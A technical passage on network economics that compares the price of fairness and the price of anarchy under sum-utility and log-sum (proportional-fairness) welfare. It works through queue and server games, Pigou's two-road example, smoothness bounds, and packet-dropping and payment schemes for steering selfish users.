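In the two-link network with two long flows, the price of fairness under α-fair sharing is 1/(2 + 2^(1/α)). It is 17% at α = 1/2, 25% for the logarithm (α = 1) and 29% at α = 2, and it approaches 33% as sharing approaches max-min fairness. For some years, a higher α gave a lower total utility in every published example. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) studied how an operator should choose from a family of α-fair objectives, with air traffic management as the test case.

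Tang, Wang and Low found in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (2006) that the pattern can reverse. Wang gives the details in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (2005). When every link carries its own short flow, a higher α never raises the total if there is only one long flow, or two that cross the same number of links. It can raise the total if there are two long flows that cross different numbers of links.

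Their example has five links in a row, two with capacity 10 and three with capacity 1,000. Each link has a short flow. One long flow crosses both small links, and another crosses the second small link and all three large ones.

| | Log-sum optimum | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Flow over the two small links | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Flow over one small and three large links | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Total of all seven flows | 3,006.3 | 3,006.7 |

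Raising α favours the flows whose routes have the highest total shadow price. Here that is the flow over the two small links, since the large links have almost no shadow price. As this flow speeds up, it slows the other long flow on the link they share. This frees 0.4 units of capacity on each of the three large links, which the short flows there use.

Both totals are less than half a percent below the largest possible total, 3,020, so the reversal is tiny. Wang shows that the gain in networks like this one can't exceed half the small links' capacity, but did not know whether other networks allow bigger gains. Wang suggests that reversals may be common in practice because real networks have many more flows than bottleneck links, but gives no measurements. The worst-case limits are consistent with this because they compare the worst network for each objective. On a particular network, max-min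 fairness can still give up less total utility than log-sum welfare.

Wang also shows that extra capacity can lower the total. Suppose four large links each carry a short flow, and two long flows each cross two of the large links and then share a fifth, much smaller link. Adding one unit of capacity to the fifth link gives the long flows one more unit between them but takes two units from the short flows, so the total falls by 1. The largest possible total doesn't change, because it leaves the long flows at zero, so the price of fairness goes up. The log-sum also goes up, but maximising it doesn't guarantee that the sum will rise. In a network of ten links under max-min fairness, adding 2 units to every link lowers the total from 55 to 54. Scaling up all capacities by the same factor can't lower the total, because every rate grows by that factor.

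### Typical losses

The loss in an ordinary network can be far from the worst case. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies the average case for indivisible goods, such as radio channels, where each user's utility for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. If very high draws are rare enough, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the numbers of users and goods grow in proportion. It also tends to zero as the number of goods grows while the number of users stays fixed. With many goods, the operator can find one for each user that suits them nearly as well as any other.

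They prove this only for max-min fairness, but their argument carries over to the log-sum optimum. They show that the total would still be close to the largest possible if every user got only what the worst-off user gets under max-min fairness. The log-sum optimum has at least as large a geometric mean as the max-min allocation, and the average is never below the geometric mean, so the log-sum optimum's total is at least as large as the total in that case.

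The convergence can be slow. For exponentially distributed utilities and one good per user, the worst-off of N users gets about log N − log log N, and the average utility at the sum optimum is about log N + 0.58. For a thousand users these are 5.0 and 7.5, so the upper bound on the loss is about a third. For a million users it is more than a fifth. The actual loss may be smaller, since most users get more than the worst-off one. Assuming independent draws also leaves out the main source of conflict in the earlier examples, which is that some users' routes always take up more capacity than others'. A phone at the edge of a radio cell has a similar disadvantage on every channel.

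### Losses without a limit

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies a different kind of sharing, in which an algorithm predicts who will benefit from a scarce resource, such as an appointment with a specialist. The paper treats each demographic group as one user, whose utility is the expected number of successful allocations per member. The predictions can be much more accurate for one group than for another.

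Suppose an algorithm divides 100 appointments between two groups of equal size. In the first group it can pick out patients with a 50% chance of having the illness, and in the second only patients with a 1% chance. Giving every appointment to the first group finds 50 cases. Max-min fairness equalises the cases found in each group, so about 98 appointments go to the second group and the total is about two cases. As the chance in the second group falls towards zero, the loss approaches 100%. Equal opportunity, which requires that people who have the illness are equally likely to get an appointment in either group, has the same effect when the illness is equally common in both. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) reports losses arbitrarily close to 100% for another equality rule when selecting people from a population.

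The log-sum optimum gives each group 50 appointments and finds 25.5 cases, a loss of 49%. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that for two groups of equal size, the log-sum optimum keeps at least half the largest total, apart from a small term for prediction errors. This matches the general limit of 1 − 1/n on the fraction lost for convex sets. Max-min fairness does so badly here because it compares the raw numbers of cases. If we first divide each group's number by the most that group could reach with all the appointments, as Bertsimas and colleagues do with their users' utilities, max-min fairness also gives each group 50. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a version of equal opportunity that uses the same division, and prove that with m groups it keeps at least 1/m of the largest total.

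## How far does selfish play fall short of each objective?

The price of anarchy measures the welfare lost when users choose for themselves, instead of an operator imposing an allocation as in the last section. For log-sum welfare, two ways of computing it can give 3 and 64,000 for the same game.

### The loss in the queue

Substituting the equilibrium rate and the log-sum optimal rate into the power formula gives the utility of each of m identical users in the queue game:

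equilibrium utility = a^a μ^(a+1) / (am + 1)^(a+1)

log-sum optimal utility = a^a μ^(a+1) / [m^a (a + 1)^(a+1)].

The second divided by the first is the factor by which each user would gain:

gain per user = (am + 1)^(a+1) / [m^a (a + 1)^(a+1)].

For a = 1 this is (m + 1)²/(4m), or 3.025 with ten users. An equal split also maximizes sum-utility welfare in this case, so the price of anarchy for that objective is also 3.025.

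For log-sum welfare, Gai and colleagues compare products of utilities, so their ratio is 3.025 to the power of ten, or about 64,000. The tenth root, 3.025, is the ratio of geometric means.

| Users (a = 1) | Ratio of sums | Ratio of products | Ratio of geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.27 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 3.025 | 64,000 | 3.025 |
| 100 | 25.5 | about 5 × 10^140 | 25.5 |

Gai and colleagues point out that their ratio goes to infinity as the number of users increases. Most of that growth occurs because each user adds another factor to the product. The ratio of geometric means is easier to interpret, since it is the typical factor by which a user's utility would rise.

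The loss per user still grows in proportion to m. The gain per user can be rewritten as

m × [(a + 1/m)/(a + 1)]^(a+1),

and for large m the bracket settles at a/(a + 1). The gain is then about 0.19m for a = 0.5, 0.25m for a = 1 and 0.30m for a = 2. Nearly all of this is delay. The server's spare capacity is μ/(am + 1) at the equilibrium and μ/(a + 1) at the optimum, so only the first shrinks as users join. With ten users and a = 1, each user sends 1.8 times as much at the equilibrium as at the optimum and waits 5.5 times as long.

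When a is above 1, the price of anarchy for the sum is larger than the ratio of geometric means by a factor of m^(a−1). For ten users with a = 2, the two figures are 34.3 and 3.43. The extra factor of ten is the price of fairness from the last section. Moving from the equilibrium to the log-sum optimum would multiply everybody's utility by 3.43, but gaining the remaining factor of ten in the sum would require shutting out nine of the ten users.

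If the users have different exponents, the ratio of geometric means depends only on their average. From the changes in rates and spare capacity worked out earlier, the move from the equilibrium to the log-sum optimum multiplies the product of utilities by

m^m × [(A + 1)/(A + m)]^(A+m),

where A is the sum of the exponents. Two users with exponents 3 and 1 have the same price of anarchy as two users with exponent 2, namely 1.157, although one of the first pair would lose from the move and both of the second pair would gain. A price of anarchy above 1 thus doesn't imply that everybody would be better off at the optimum.

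### Choosing among servers

The loss has no upper limit in the queue game, but it does in a class of server games that Bilò and colleagues score by the geometric mean of the clients' costs. Each of n clients picks from the servers open to them. A server's delay is a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most p in its load, which is the number of clients who picked it. If clients' tasks differ in size, the load is the total size of the server's tasks, and bigger tasks count more in the mean.

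They proved that the price of anarchy for this class is exactly 2^p. If each client is a negligible part of the total load, the price of anarchy is e^(p/e), or about 1.44^p. The table compares these worst cases with the known worst cases for the sum of costs.

| Degree p | Geometric mean | Sum, tasks of equal size | Sum, tasks of any size | Geometric mean, negligible clients | Sum, negligible clients |
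|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.58 | 9.91 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 8 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 3.02 | 1.90 |

The proof of the 2^p upper bound is short and adapts Shilov and colleagues' argument for utilities. For tasks of equal size, let server j have k_j clients at the equilibrium and o_j at the optimum.

1. Suppose a client whose optimal server is j switches to it alone. The server then has at most k_j + o_j clients, so the client's cost is at most f_j(k_j + o_j), where f_j is the delay function. At an equilibrium the client's present cost can't be higher than that.
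2. Multiplying the load by some factor t of at least 1 multiplies a polynomial of this kind by at most t^p. So f_j(k_j + o_j) is at most [(k_j + o_j)/o_j]^p times f_j(o_j), and f_j(o_j) is what the client pays at the optimum.
3. Taking geometric means over all clients, the price of anarchy is at most the p-th power of the geometric mean of (k_j + o_j)/o_j. A geometric mean is never above the average. To find the average, note that server j contributes o_j terms of this size, which add up to k_j + o_j. Over all servers that comes to at most 2n, so the average is at most 2.

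In its simplest form, a construction by Bilò and colleagues shows that the limit can't be improved. For p = 1, let server j have delay x/2^(j−1) when x clients use it, and let client j choose between servers j and j + 1. The last client's second option is a spare server just as fast as the first. If every client uses their first server, client j has delay 1/2^(j−1). Any client except the last who switched alone would share a server twice as fast with one other client, leaving their delay unchanged. The last client's delay would also stay the same, so this is an equilibrium. If all the clients switched together, every delay except the last client's would halve. With ten clients, the geometric mean of the delays at equilibrium is 2^0.9, or about 1.87, times the geometric mean after the switch, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of clients grows.

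The better arrangement in this chain is also an equilibrium, since a client who moved back would share a slower server. Gai and colleagues also calculate the price of stability, which compares the optimum with the best equilibrium. It is 1 for the chain. The queue has only one equilibrium, so its price of stability equals its price of anarchy. Users in the chain have a coordination problem, which a one-off announcement by the operator could solve.

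### Why logarithms don't convert the proofs for the sum

Since log-sum welfare is a sum, it is tempting to take a proof about sums of costs and put the logarithm of each cost in place of the cost. The result would limit only the ratio of the two log-sums, say to R, and that amounts to

geometric mean at the equilibrium ≤ (geometric mean at the optimum)^R.

If R = 2 and the optimal mean is 10 minutes, this allows a mean of 100 minutes, ten times the optimum. In seconds, the same statement allows a mean 600 times the optimum. Limiting the ratio of the means requires limiting the difference between the two log-sums. The proof for the servers does this by comparing each client's cost with a multiple of its cost at the optimum.

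Under the sum, selfish play is as bad in the worst case when each client picks one server as when each picks a set of resources, such as a route over several links. Under the geometric mean with linear delays, the worst-case ratio is 2 for single servers but n for general sets of resources. The limit of 2^p therefore doesn't extend to networks like Kelly's, where traffic crosses many links.

Bilò and colleagues also study an operator who assigns clients one at a time as they arrive, without knowing who will come later. The best such method loses a factor of 4^p in the worst case, which is a worse guarantee than selfish clients have at equilibrium.

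In the table, selfish play looks less harmful under the geometric mean than under the sum, except with negligible clients. This is partly because the geometric mean of costs is less sensitive than the average to harm concentrated on a few people. Suppose that 100 clients each have a delay of 1, and selfish play multiplies one client's delay by 100. The average delay nearly doubles, but the geometric mean rises by only 4.7%. With utilities, the geometric mean is more sensitive to such harm than the average. If one user in a hundred drops from a utility of 1 to 0.01, the average falls by 1% and the geometric mean by 4.5%.

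### Pigou's two roads

The figure of 1.44 for negligible clients comes from a small example, which *Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002) traces to Arthur Pigou's 1920 treatise. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. One is long and wide and always takes an hour. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and takes an hour.

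The average delay is x × x + (1 − x) × 1 hours, which is smallest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy for the sum is therefore 60/45 = 4/3. Roughgarden proved that no network with linear delays and negligible users has a higher one.

For the geometric mean of delays, the average logarithm is x log x + (1 − x) log 1. The second term is zero, and x log x is smallest when log x = −1, so the best fraction is x = 1/e, or about 37%. The geometric mean there is e^(−1/e), or about 0.69 hours. At equilibrium it is 1 hour, so the price of anarchy is e^(1/e), or about 1.44. If the narrow road takes x^p hours, the best fraction is still 1/e and the price of anarchy becomes e^(p/e).

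An analyst could also treat the time each driver saves relative to some limit as that driver's utility. With a limit of 2 hours, a driver on the wide road saves 1 hour and a driver on the narrow road saves 2 − x. The average logarithm of the savings is x log(2 − x), which is largest at x = 0.545.

| Outcome | Share on the narrow road | Delay on the narrow road | Delay on the wide road | Average delay |
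|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 60 min | (nobody) | 60 min |
| Smallest sum of delays | 50% | 30 min | 60 min | 45 min |
| Smallest product of delays | 37% | 22 min | 60 min | 46 min |
| Largest product of savings | 54.5% | 33 min | 60 min | 45.1 min |

Minimising the product of delays sends more drivers onto the longer route than minimising their sum, so that a smaller group can have a faster trip. This widens the gap between the two groups from 30 to 38 minutes and slightly increases the average delay. Maximising the product of savings narrows the gap to 27 minutes and barely increases the average delay. Both objectives are equivalent to optimising a sum of logarithms, but they depart from the sum optimum in opposite directions.

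The savings depend on the limit. If drivers give up at 66 minutes, the best fraction is about 66%, which narrows the gap to about 20 minutes. If they would put up with any delay at all, it approaches the sum optimum of 50%. For every limit above an hour, though, the move is towards equality. (Equality alone can't be the goal here, since the only outcome with equal delays is the equilibrium, which is no better for anybody than the alternatives and worse for many.)

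Suppose a queue of capacity 10, whose delay isn't a polynomial, replaces the narrow road in the same example. The total traffic is 9, and the other road's fixed delay equals the queue's delay when all the traffic uses it. Roughgarden's formula for queues then gives a price of anarchy of (1 + √(10/(10 − 9)))/2, or 2.08, for the sum of delays, and the corresponding calculation for their geometric mean gives 2.52. With traffic of 9.9 the figures are 5.5 and 11.5, and both go to infinity as the traffic approaches capacity.

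### Does a small product of costs mean a fair outcome?

In the 2022 journal version, Bilò and colleagues qualified their earlier claim that minimising the geometric mean balances equity and efficiency. They say that for costs, the geometric mean violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which transferring benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and their ranking doesn't reverse. For example, minimising the geometric mean favours costs of 1 and 9 over costs of 5 and 5, because cutting a cost by a given amount lowers the mean more when that cost is smaller.

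The journal version defends the measure differently. It argues that a minute saved on a five-minute job is worth more than a minute saved on an hour-long one. Suppose one client has a big task that takes at least 1,000 seconds, and nine others have small tasks that take at least 10 seconds each. In one arrangement the big task takes 1,400 seconds and each small one takes 20. In another, the big task takes 1,500 seconds and each small one takes 10. The big task dominates the sum, so the first arrangement has the lower sum, 1,580 to 1,590, even though the second halves the time for every small task and lengthens the big one by only 7%. The geometric mean is lower in the second.

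This is a good argument for measuring delay relative to the size of the task, but doing so doesn't require the geometric mean. If each cost is divided by that client's minimum, the first arrangement costs one client 1.4 and the other nine 2 each, while the second costs them 1.5 and 1. The plain sum of these figures is also lower for the second arrangement, at 10.5 against 19.4, and it rates costs of 1 and 9 the same as 5 and 5. The geometric mean does have the practical advantage that it can be used without knowing the minimum costs, since dividing by them doesn't change its ranking.

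The claim of fairness also holds if utility means speed. Speed is the reciprocal of delay, so the outcome with the smallest product of delays has the largest product of speeds. Suppose two users each download a 90-megabyte file. If the downloads take 1 and 9 minutes, the speeds are 90 and 10 megabytes per minute, and if both take 5 minutes, both speeds are 18. Log-sum welfare prefers the first outcome because the slower user loses proportionally less speed than the faster user gains. Proportional fairness of rates would rank the two outcomes the same way. But a user who waits 9 minutes instead of 5 is unlikely to care that the other user's speed went up fivefold. The logarithm gives more weight to gains for users with low utility, so it first has to be decided whether utility means speed or time saved, and the two definitions can favour opposite outcomes.

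Economists who study how to divide unpleasant tasks have had the same trouble with the product of utilities. For desirable goods, the product has a well-known justification under fairly general assumptions about preferences. If everybody gets an equal budget of artificial money, and prices are set so that people's preferred purchases exactly use up the goods, the resulting division has the largest product of utilities and nobody prefers anyone else's share. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to chores, where each person must earn the same amount and picks the least unpleasant way to do it.

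In one of their examples, two people divide three chores. The first person's disutilities are 1, 3 and 1, and the second's are 2, 1 and 1. Minimising the product of total disutilities leads to giving everything to one of them, since the other then has zero disutility and the product is zero. A zero is fatal in a product of utilities, but in a product of costs it beats every other outcome, no matter how badly anybody else does. The divisions that come from equal earnings are

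| First person's disutility | Second person's disutility | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the efficient division with the largest product, which here is the equal division, although they offer no specific ethical argument for it. So when the aim is to share a burden, their rule maximizes the product, whereas Bilò and colleagues minimize it.

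That rule also has problems. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, show that the number of equal-earnings divisions can grow exponentially with the number of people and chores, and that no way of choosing among them varies smoothly with people's preferences. For chores they favour giving each person the same fraction of the disutility that person would have from doing everything. In the example that fraction is a third, which is 1.67 for the first person and 1.33 for the second. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Matching Markets with Chores*, where each person must take exactly one unit of work in total, give examples in which natural extensions of the product rule to chores are highly inefficient. On Pigou's roads the largest-product rule would be absurd, because it would lead back towards the equilibrium. Any split that leaves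 a few drivers on the wide road is efficient, and the product of delays is largest when nearly everybody is on the narrow one.

If network delays have a natural limit, it seems better to score them by how far they fall below it. Otherwise, an analyst who wants to penalise long delays can use the sum of squared delays or the longest delay, without a logarithm.

### Multiplicative smoothness

Many proofs about the price of anarchy for the sum use a condition called smoothness. It uses the utility each user would get by switching alone from their choice in an outcome s to their choice in another outcome s′, while the others keep their choices in s. The game is smooth if, for every s and s′, these utilities add up to at least a fixed multiple of the total utility at s′ minus a fixed multiple of the total at s. The two multiples give a limit on the price of anarchy, but they change when one user's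 utility is measured in a different unit, even though the users' behaviour stays the same.

Shilov and colleagues replaced the totals with geometric means. Write W(s) for the geometric mean of the users' utilities at s, measured from a zero point that is worse for everybody than any other outcome. The game is multiplicatively smooth with constants K ≥ 1 and 0 < q ≤ 1 if, for all outcomes s and s′,

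geometric mean of the one-person switches ≥ (1/K) × W(s′)^q × W(s)^(1−q).

(They call the constants Λ and λ, letters that stand for sending rates in the queue game.) The exponents q and 1 − q sum to 1, so changing the unit of one user's utility multiplies both sides by the same number. Taking logarithms turns K into a constant subtracted from the right-hand side, which is the form the converted proofs for the sum lacked.

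The limit on the price of anarchy takes three lines. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the outcome with the largest W. No user gains by switching alone to their choice in s*, so W(s) is at least the geometric mean of those switches. By the condition,

W(s) ≥ (1/K) × W(s*)^q × W(s)^(1−q).

Dividing both sides by W(s)^(1−q) and taking the q-th root gives

W(s*)/W(s) ≤ K^(1/q).

The smoothness bound can be far from the true price of anarchy. In the two-user game from the first section, the equilibrium payoffs are (3, 3), the log-sum optimum gives (4, 4), and a user who alone sends a little gets 1. With s at (3, 3) and s′ at (4, 4), the geometric mean of the payoffs from the one-person switches is 1, so K has to be at least 4 when q = 1. A smaller q makes K^(1/q) larger, so the method can't prove a bound better than 4, while the price of anarchy is 4/3. The gap arises because smoothness has to hold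 for every pair of outcomes, and a user who cooperates alone does very badly in this game.

Suppose clients choose among servers, each server divides its capacity equally among the clients who pick it, and a client's utility is their rate. A client who switches alone to their optimal server j shares it with at most k_j + o_j − 1 others, and so gets at least o_j/(k_j + o_j) of their optimal rate. The averaging step from the proof for delays then gives K = 2 with q = 1, so the worst equilibrium has at least half the largest possible geometric mean. Shilov and colleagues consider utilities that are sums of terms such as 1/x and 1/x², up to 1/x^p, where x is the server's load. For these utilities, the largest possible geometric mean is at most 2^p times that of the worst equilibrium. The chain of servers shows that the factor of 2 can't be improved when clients have access to only some servers.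 If capacities double along the chain, each client but the last would get twice the rate if all moved together.

### Users who randomise or learn

Real users may never settle on fixed choices. In no-regret learning, users play the same game repeatedly, and each adjusts so that in the long run their average utility is at least what the best single fixed choice would have given them. The long-run frequencies of outcomes then approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium, a lottery over outcomes in which no user would do better on average by committing in advance to one choice. Every ordinary equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so is every equilibrium in which users randomise independently.

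With q = 1, the bound of K holds for all of these lotteries. In any such lottery, each user's expected utility is at least what they could expect from always switching to their choice in s*, so the same inequality holds for the geometric means across users. By a form of Hölder's inequality, the geometric mean of the expected utilities from switching is at least the expected value of the geometric mean of the utilities from switching. Smoothness implies that the geometric mean of the utilities from switching is at least W(s*)/K for each outcome in the lottery. The geometric mean of the users' expected utilities is therefore at least W(s*)/K.

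Shilov and colleagues prove this only for q = 1. For smaller q, the right-hand side of the smoothness condition contains W(s), which varies over the lottery. The last step of the argument then fails because the average of W(s)^(1−q) can be lower than the same expression evaluated at the expected utilities. The argument also fails for costs, because a bound on costs needs an upper bound on the geometric mean of the averages, and Hölder's inequality gives only a lower bound. Their paper leaves a full treatment of cost games to future work.

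The comparisons above score a lottery by the geometric mean of expected utilities. Averaging the outcomes' scores instead can change whether selfish play looks better or worse than the optimum. Suppose that in the two-user game, when both users send a lot, they interfere so badly that each gets 0.5 instead of 3.

| | User 2 sends a little | User 2 sends a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 sends a little** | 4, 4 | 1, 9 |
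| **User 1 sends a lot** | 9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Now (9, 1) and (1, 9) are both equilibria, and the log-sum optimum is (4, 4). The coin toss between the two equilibria, which was the earlier example of the logarithm conflicting with the independence axiom, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each user expects 5 from following the coin, but only 4.75 from committing in advance to sending a lot and 2.5 from committing to sending a little. The geometric mean of the two users' utilities is 4 at the optimum. For the toss, it is 5 if computed from expected utilities and 3 if computed for each outcome and then averaged.

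In another equilibrium, the users randomise independently, each sending a lot about 91% of the time, and each has an expected utility of 1.27. The optimum is 4, so the ratio of optimum to equilibrium is 3.1 if the log-sum score is computed from expected utilities and 4.2 if the score is averaged over the random outcomes.

For a network, the better method depends on how often the coin is tossed. If it is tossed every second, each user's average utility over an hour is close to 5, and the geometric mean of expected utilities describes the users' experience well. If it is tossed once a year, one of the two users has a bad year, and an analyst who chose the logarithm to protect users from low utility has a reason to average the scores instead.

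## Can selfish users be led to the log-sum optimum?

An operator who can't tell users what to send can change the game they play, for example by dropping packets, charging for capacity, withholding some capacity or handing out budgets. In the queue game, dropping packets works very well for identical users but can fail badly when users differ. Charging money steers users towards the sum-utility optimum rather than the log-sum optimum.

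### A hard limit on traffic

Selfish users overload the queue. With μ = 6, two users and a throughput exponent of a = 2, they send a total of 4.8, while the best total by either welfare measure is 4. To prevent this, the server could accept all packets when the total is at most 4 and drop them all when it is higher. Gai and colleagues found that, under this rule, any division of the best total between the users is an equilibrium.

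Suppose one user sends 1. The other would like to send 2(6 − 1)/3 ≈ 3.33, but gets nothing through above 3, so it sends exactly 3. The user who sends 1 would like to send 2, but sending any more would trigger the limit. So (3, 1) is an equilibrium, and so are (2, 2) and (4, 0). At (4, 0), the second user can't get anything through while the first keeps sending 4.

In the limit, the total is correct, but its division between the users is not determined. Since (4, 0) is an equilibrium, the price of anarchy for log-sum welfare is infinite. For sum-utility welfare, (4, 0) is optimal, and the worst equilibrium is the equal split, which gives half as much total utility.

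### A gradual rule

Gai and colleagues therefore propose a rule that starts gently. The server keeps all packets up to a total rate r_1 and drops all of them above a higher rate r_2. In between, the fraction it drops rises in a straight line. The rule resembles Random Early Detection, a method of congestion avoidance on the Internet, and the server needs to know only the total rate. If P is the fraction of packets that the server keeps, user i's utility becomes

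u_i = (λ_i P)^a (μ − ΛP).

In the example, r_1 = 4.3012 and r_2 = 4.622. At the equilibrium, each user sends 2.17 and the server drops a tenth of that. The remaining 1.95 is close to the optimal 2.

Both users choose to send enough to trigger the dropping because the server also drops the other user's packets, which shortens the queue. If one user sends 0.01 more, P falls from 0.90 to 0.87. That user's throughput falls by 3%, which lowers their utility by 6% because a = 2, but spare capacity rises by 6%, so the two effects cancel. If the user instead sends 0.01 less, more packets get through but the queue lengthens, and the effects again cancel.

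| | Each user sends | Each user gets through | Utility of each | Ratio of products | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.91 | 1.340 | 2.31 |
| Gradual rule | 2.17 | 1.95 | 7.99 | 1.004 | 2.00 |
| Log-sum optimum | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

Gai and colleagues report that the ratio of products falls from 1.3396 to 1.0455, but they calculate 1.0455 from the rates before dropping. The utility formula uses the rates that get through. With those, the ratio is 1.0037, so the scheme does better than they report.

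They prove that a suitable linear rule can bring the ratio as close to 1 as the operator likes. The rule has to be steeper the closer the target is to the optimum, and no finite slope reaches the optimum exactly.

They also prove that the equilibrium is unique and that users reach it by repeatedly choosing their best responses. The uniqueness holds only among outcomes in which some traffic gets through. If both users send 5, the server drops everything, and neither user can change this alone because the other's 5 already exceeds r_2. This is also an equilibrium, with zero utility for both users. It is fragile because either user could cut back without losing anything, though they would gain nothing either.

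The convergence proof relies on a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever a user gains by changing their own rate. The function in the paper doesn't do this. If one user sends 2.17 and the other moves from 2.13 to 2.15, the one who moves gains 2.5% and the function falls by 7%. The mistake is that it includes P^a once for every user. Including it only once gives

(λ_1 × … × λ_m)^a × P^a × (μ − ΛP),

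which is user i's utility multiplied by the other users' sending rates to the power a. User i has no influence on those rates, so the function rises exactly when u_i does. The argument for convergence then goes through for users with the same exponent who revise their rates one at a time.

### Errors in measuring the traffic

A real server has to estimate the total rate from the packets it sees, and a steep dropping rule magnifies errors in that estimate. In the example, the server goes from dropping no packets to dropping all of them as the total rate rises by 0.32, or about 7% of the total rate. With an exact estimate it drops 10% of packets, but it drops none if the estimate is 1% too low and 23% if the estimate is 1% too high.

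Gai and colleagues simulated this with three users and a = 2. The server estimated the rate in each time slot from the previous slot. Faster servers did better because random variation matters less when there are more packets. With an average of 400 packets per slot, the count typically varies by about 20, or 5%, compared with about 1.6% at 4,000 packets. The ratio could be very bad for slow servers, though averaging over ten slots helped. Aiming for a ratio very close to 1 could make the result worse, since it required a steeper rule. The simulated users kept sending at the intended equilibrium rates throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether users who see erratic dropping would settle there.

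### The scheme works for only one of the two objectives

Gai and colleagues claim that their scheme brings both sum-utility and log-sum welfare arbitrarily close to the optimum. For the sum, this is true only if a is at most 1. When a is greater than 1, even the best equal split falls short of the sum-utility optimum by the factor m^(a−1) found earlier, which is 2 in the example. There the scheme reduces the ratio of sums from 2.31 to 2.00, and no steeper rule can bring it below 2. Yet in their simulations, with three users and a = 2, the ratio approaches 1 for both objectives. That is possible only if they compared the sum with its value at the best equal split, because the ratio to the true optimum can't be less than 3.

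Changing the shape of the rule wouldn't help. The rule depends only on the total rate, so it treats identical users alike, and swapping two users' rates at an equilibrium gives another equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium with traffic, it must be an equal split. To reach the sum optimum for a above 1, the server would have to treat identical users differently or use a rule with several equilibria, such as the hard limit.

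### Users with different exponents

The scheme assumes that all users have the same exponent, and Gai and colleagues leave other cases to future work. This assumption is essential. Suppose the exponents are 3 and 1, and the server uses the rule from the example.

| | Rates that get through | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 3.6, 1.2 | 56, 1.44 | 81 |
| Log-sum optimum | 3, 1 | 54, 2 | 108 |
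| Gradual rule | 0.22, 2.78 | 0.03, 8.35 | 0.26 |

The first user, who cares more about throughput, ends up with almost none because the two users want different amounts of dropping. The second user cares more about delay and is happy to send more than 4 and have the server drop a third of it, because the queue stays short. The first user can reduce the dropping only by sending less, and the second pushes it back up, until the first has nearly withdrawn. By log-sum welfare, this outcome is far worse than having no scheme.

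Selfish users can miss the log-sum optimum even when they differ only slightly. With exponents of 2.1 and 1.9, the log-sum optimal rates are 2.1 and 1.9, but the first user sends 1.53 and the second sends 2.81. A steeper rule brings identical users closer to the optimum but moves different users further from it.

### Payments

Kelly's payment scheme reaches the sum-utility optimum when users take the price as given. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, asked what happens when users realise that their own payments push the price up. On a single link of capacity C, each user's share of the link equals their share of all payments, so the price per unit of rate is the total paid divided by C. A little more money buys less extra rate than the current price suggests, because it also raises the price of the rate the user already has. At an equilibrium,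 every user with a positive rate x_r therefore satisfies

U_r′(x_r) × (1 − x_r/C) = price.

A user with a tiny share of the link behaves as if the price were fixed, but a user with half the link acts as if extra rate were worth half its true value. Large users therefore reduce their demand the most, and total utility would rise if some rate moved from smaller users to larger ones.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium still has at least 3/4 of the maximum total utility. They first show that linear utilities are the worst case. Let C = 1, let user 1 value rate at 1 per unit, and let many small users share whatever user 1 leaves. The sum-utility optimum gives everything to user 1, for a total of 1. If user 1 gets x at the equilibrium, the price is 1 − x, and since the small users treat the price as fixed, that must also be their value per unit. The total is then

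x + (1 − x)²,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. So the worst case has one user who values rate at 1 and a crowd who value it at about 1/2, and each side gets half the link.

This failure looks like an improvement under log-sum welfare, because the crowd would get nothing at the sum-utility optimum. It also looks like one in the earlier example with utilities 4√x_1 and 2√x_2 and a link of capacity 5.

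| | Rates | Sum | Product | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users take the price as given | 4, 1 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Users foresee their effect on the price | 3.07, 1.93 | 9.79 | 19.5 | 2.2 |
| Equal split | 2.5, 2.5 | 9.49 | 20 | 0 |

Foresight lowers total utility by 2% and moves the users most of the way to the log-sum optimum. This shift is accidental, and the operator can't control its size. With a large number of small users, foresight would have almost no effect.

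The 3/4 bound also holds for networks in which users pay each link separately, but only after a change to the rules. Suppose every user crosses two links and the second has more capacity than the first. If anyone pays for the second link, some user is paying for more of it than they can use and gains by paying less. If nobody pays for it, nobody gets through, and a user gains by paying a tiny amount. So there is no equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting a user have capacity for free on a link that nobody else pays for. For links whose capacity isn't fixed and whose price rises with load, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) puts the largest loss at about 34% of the surplus, which is total utility minus the links' costs.

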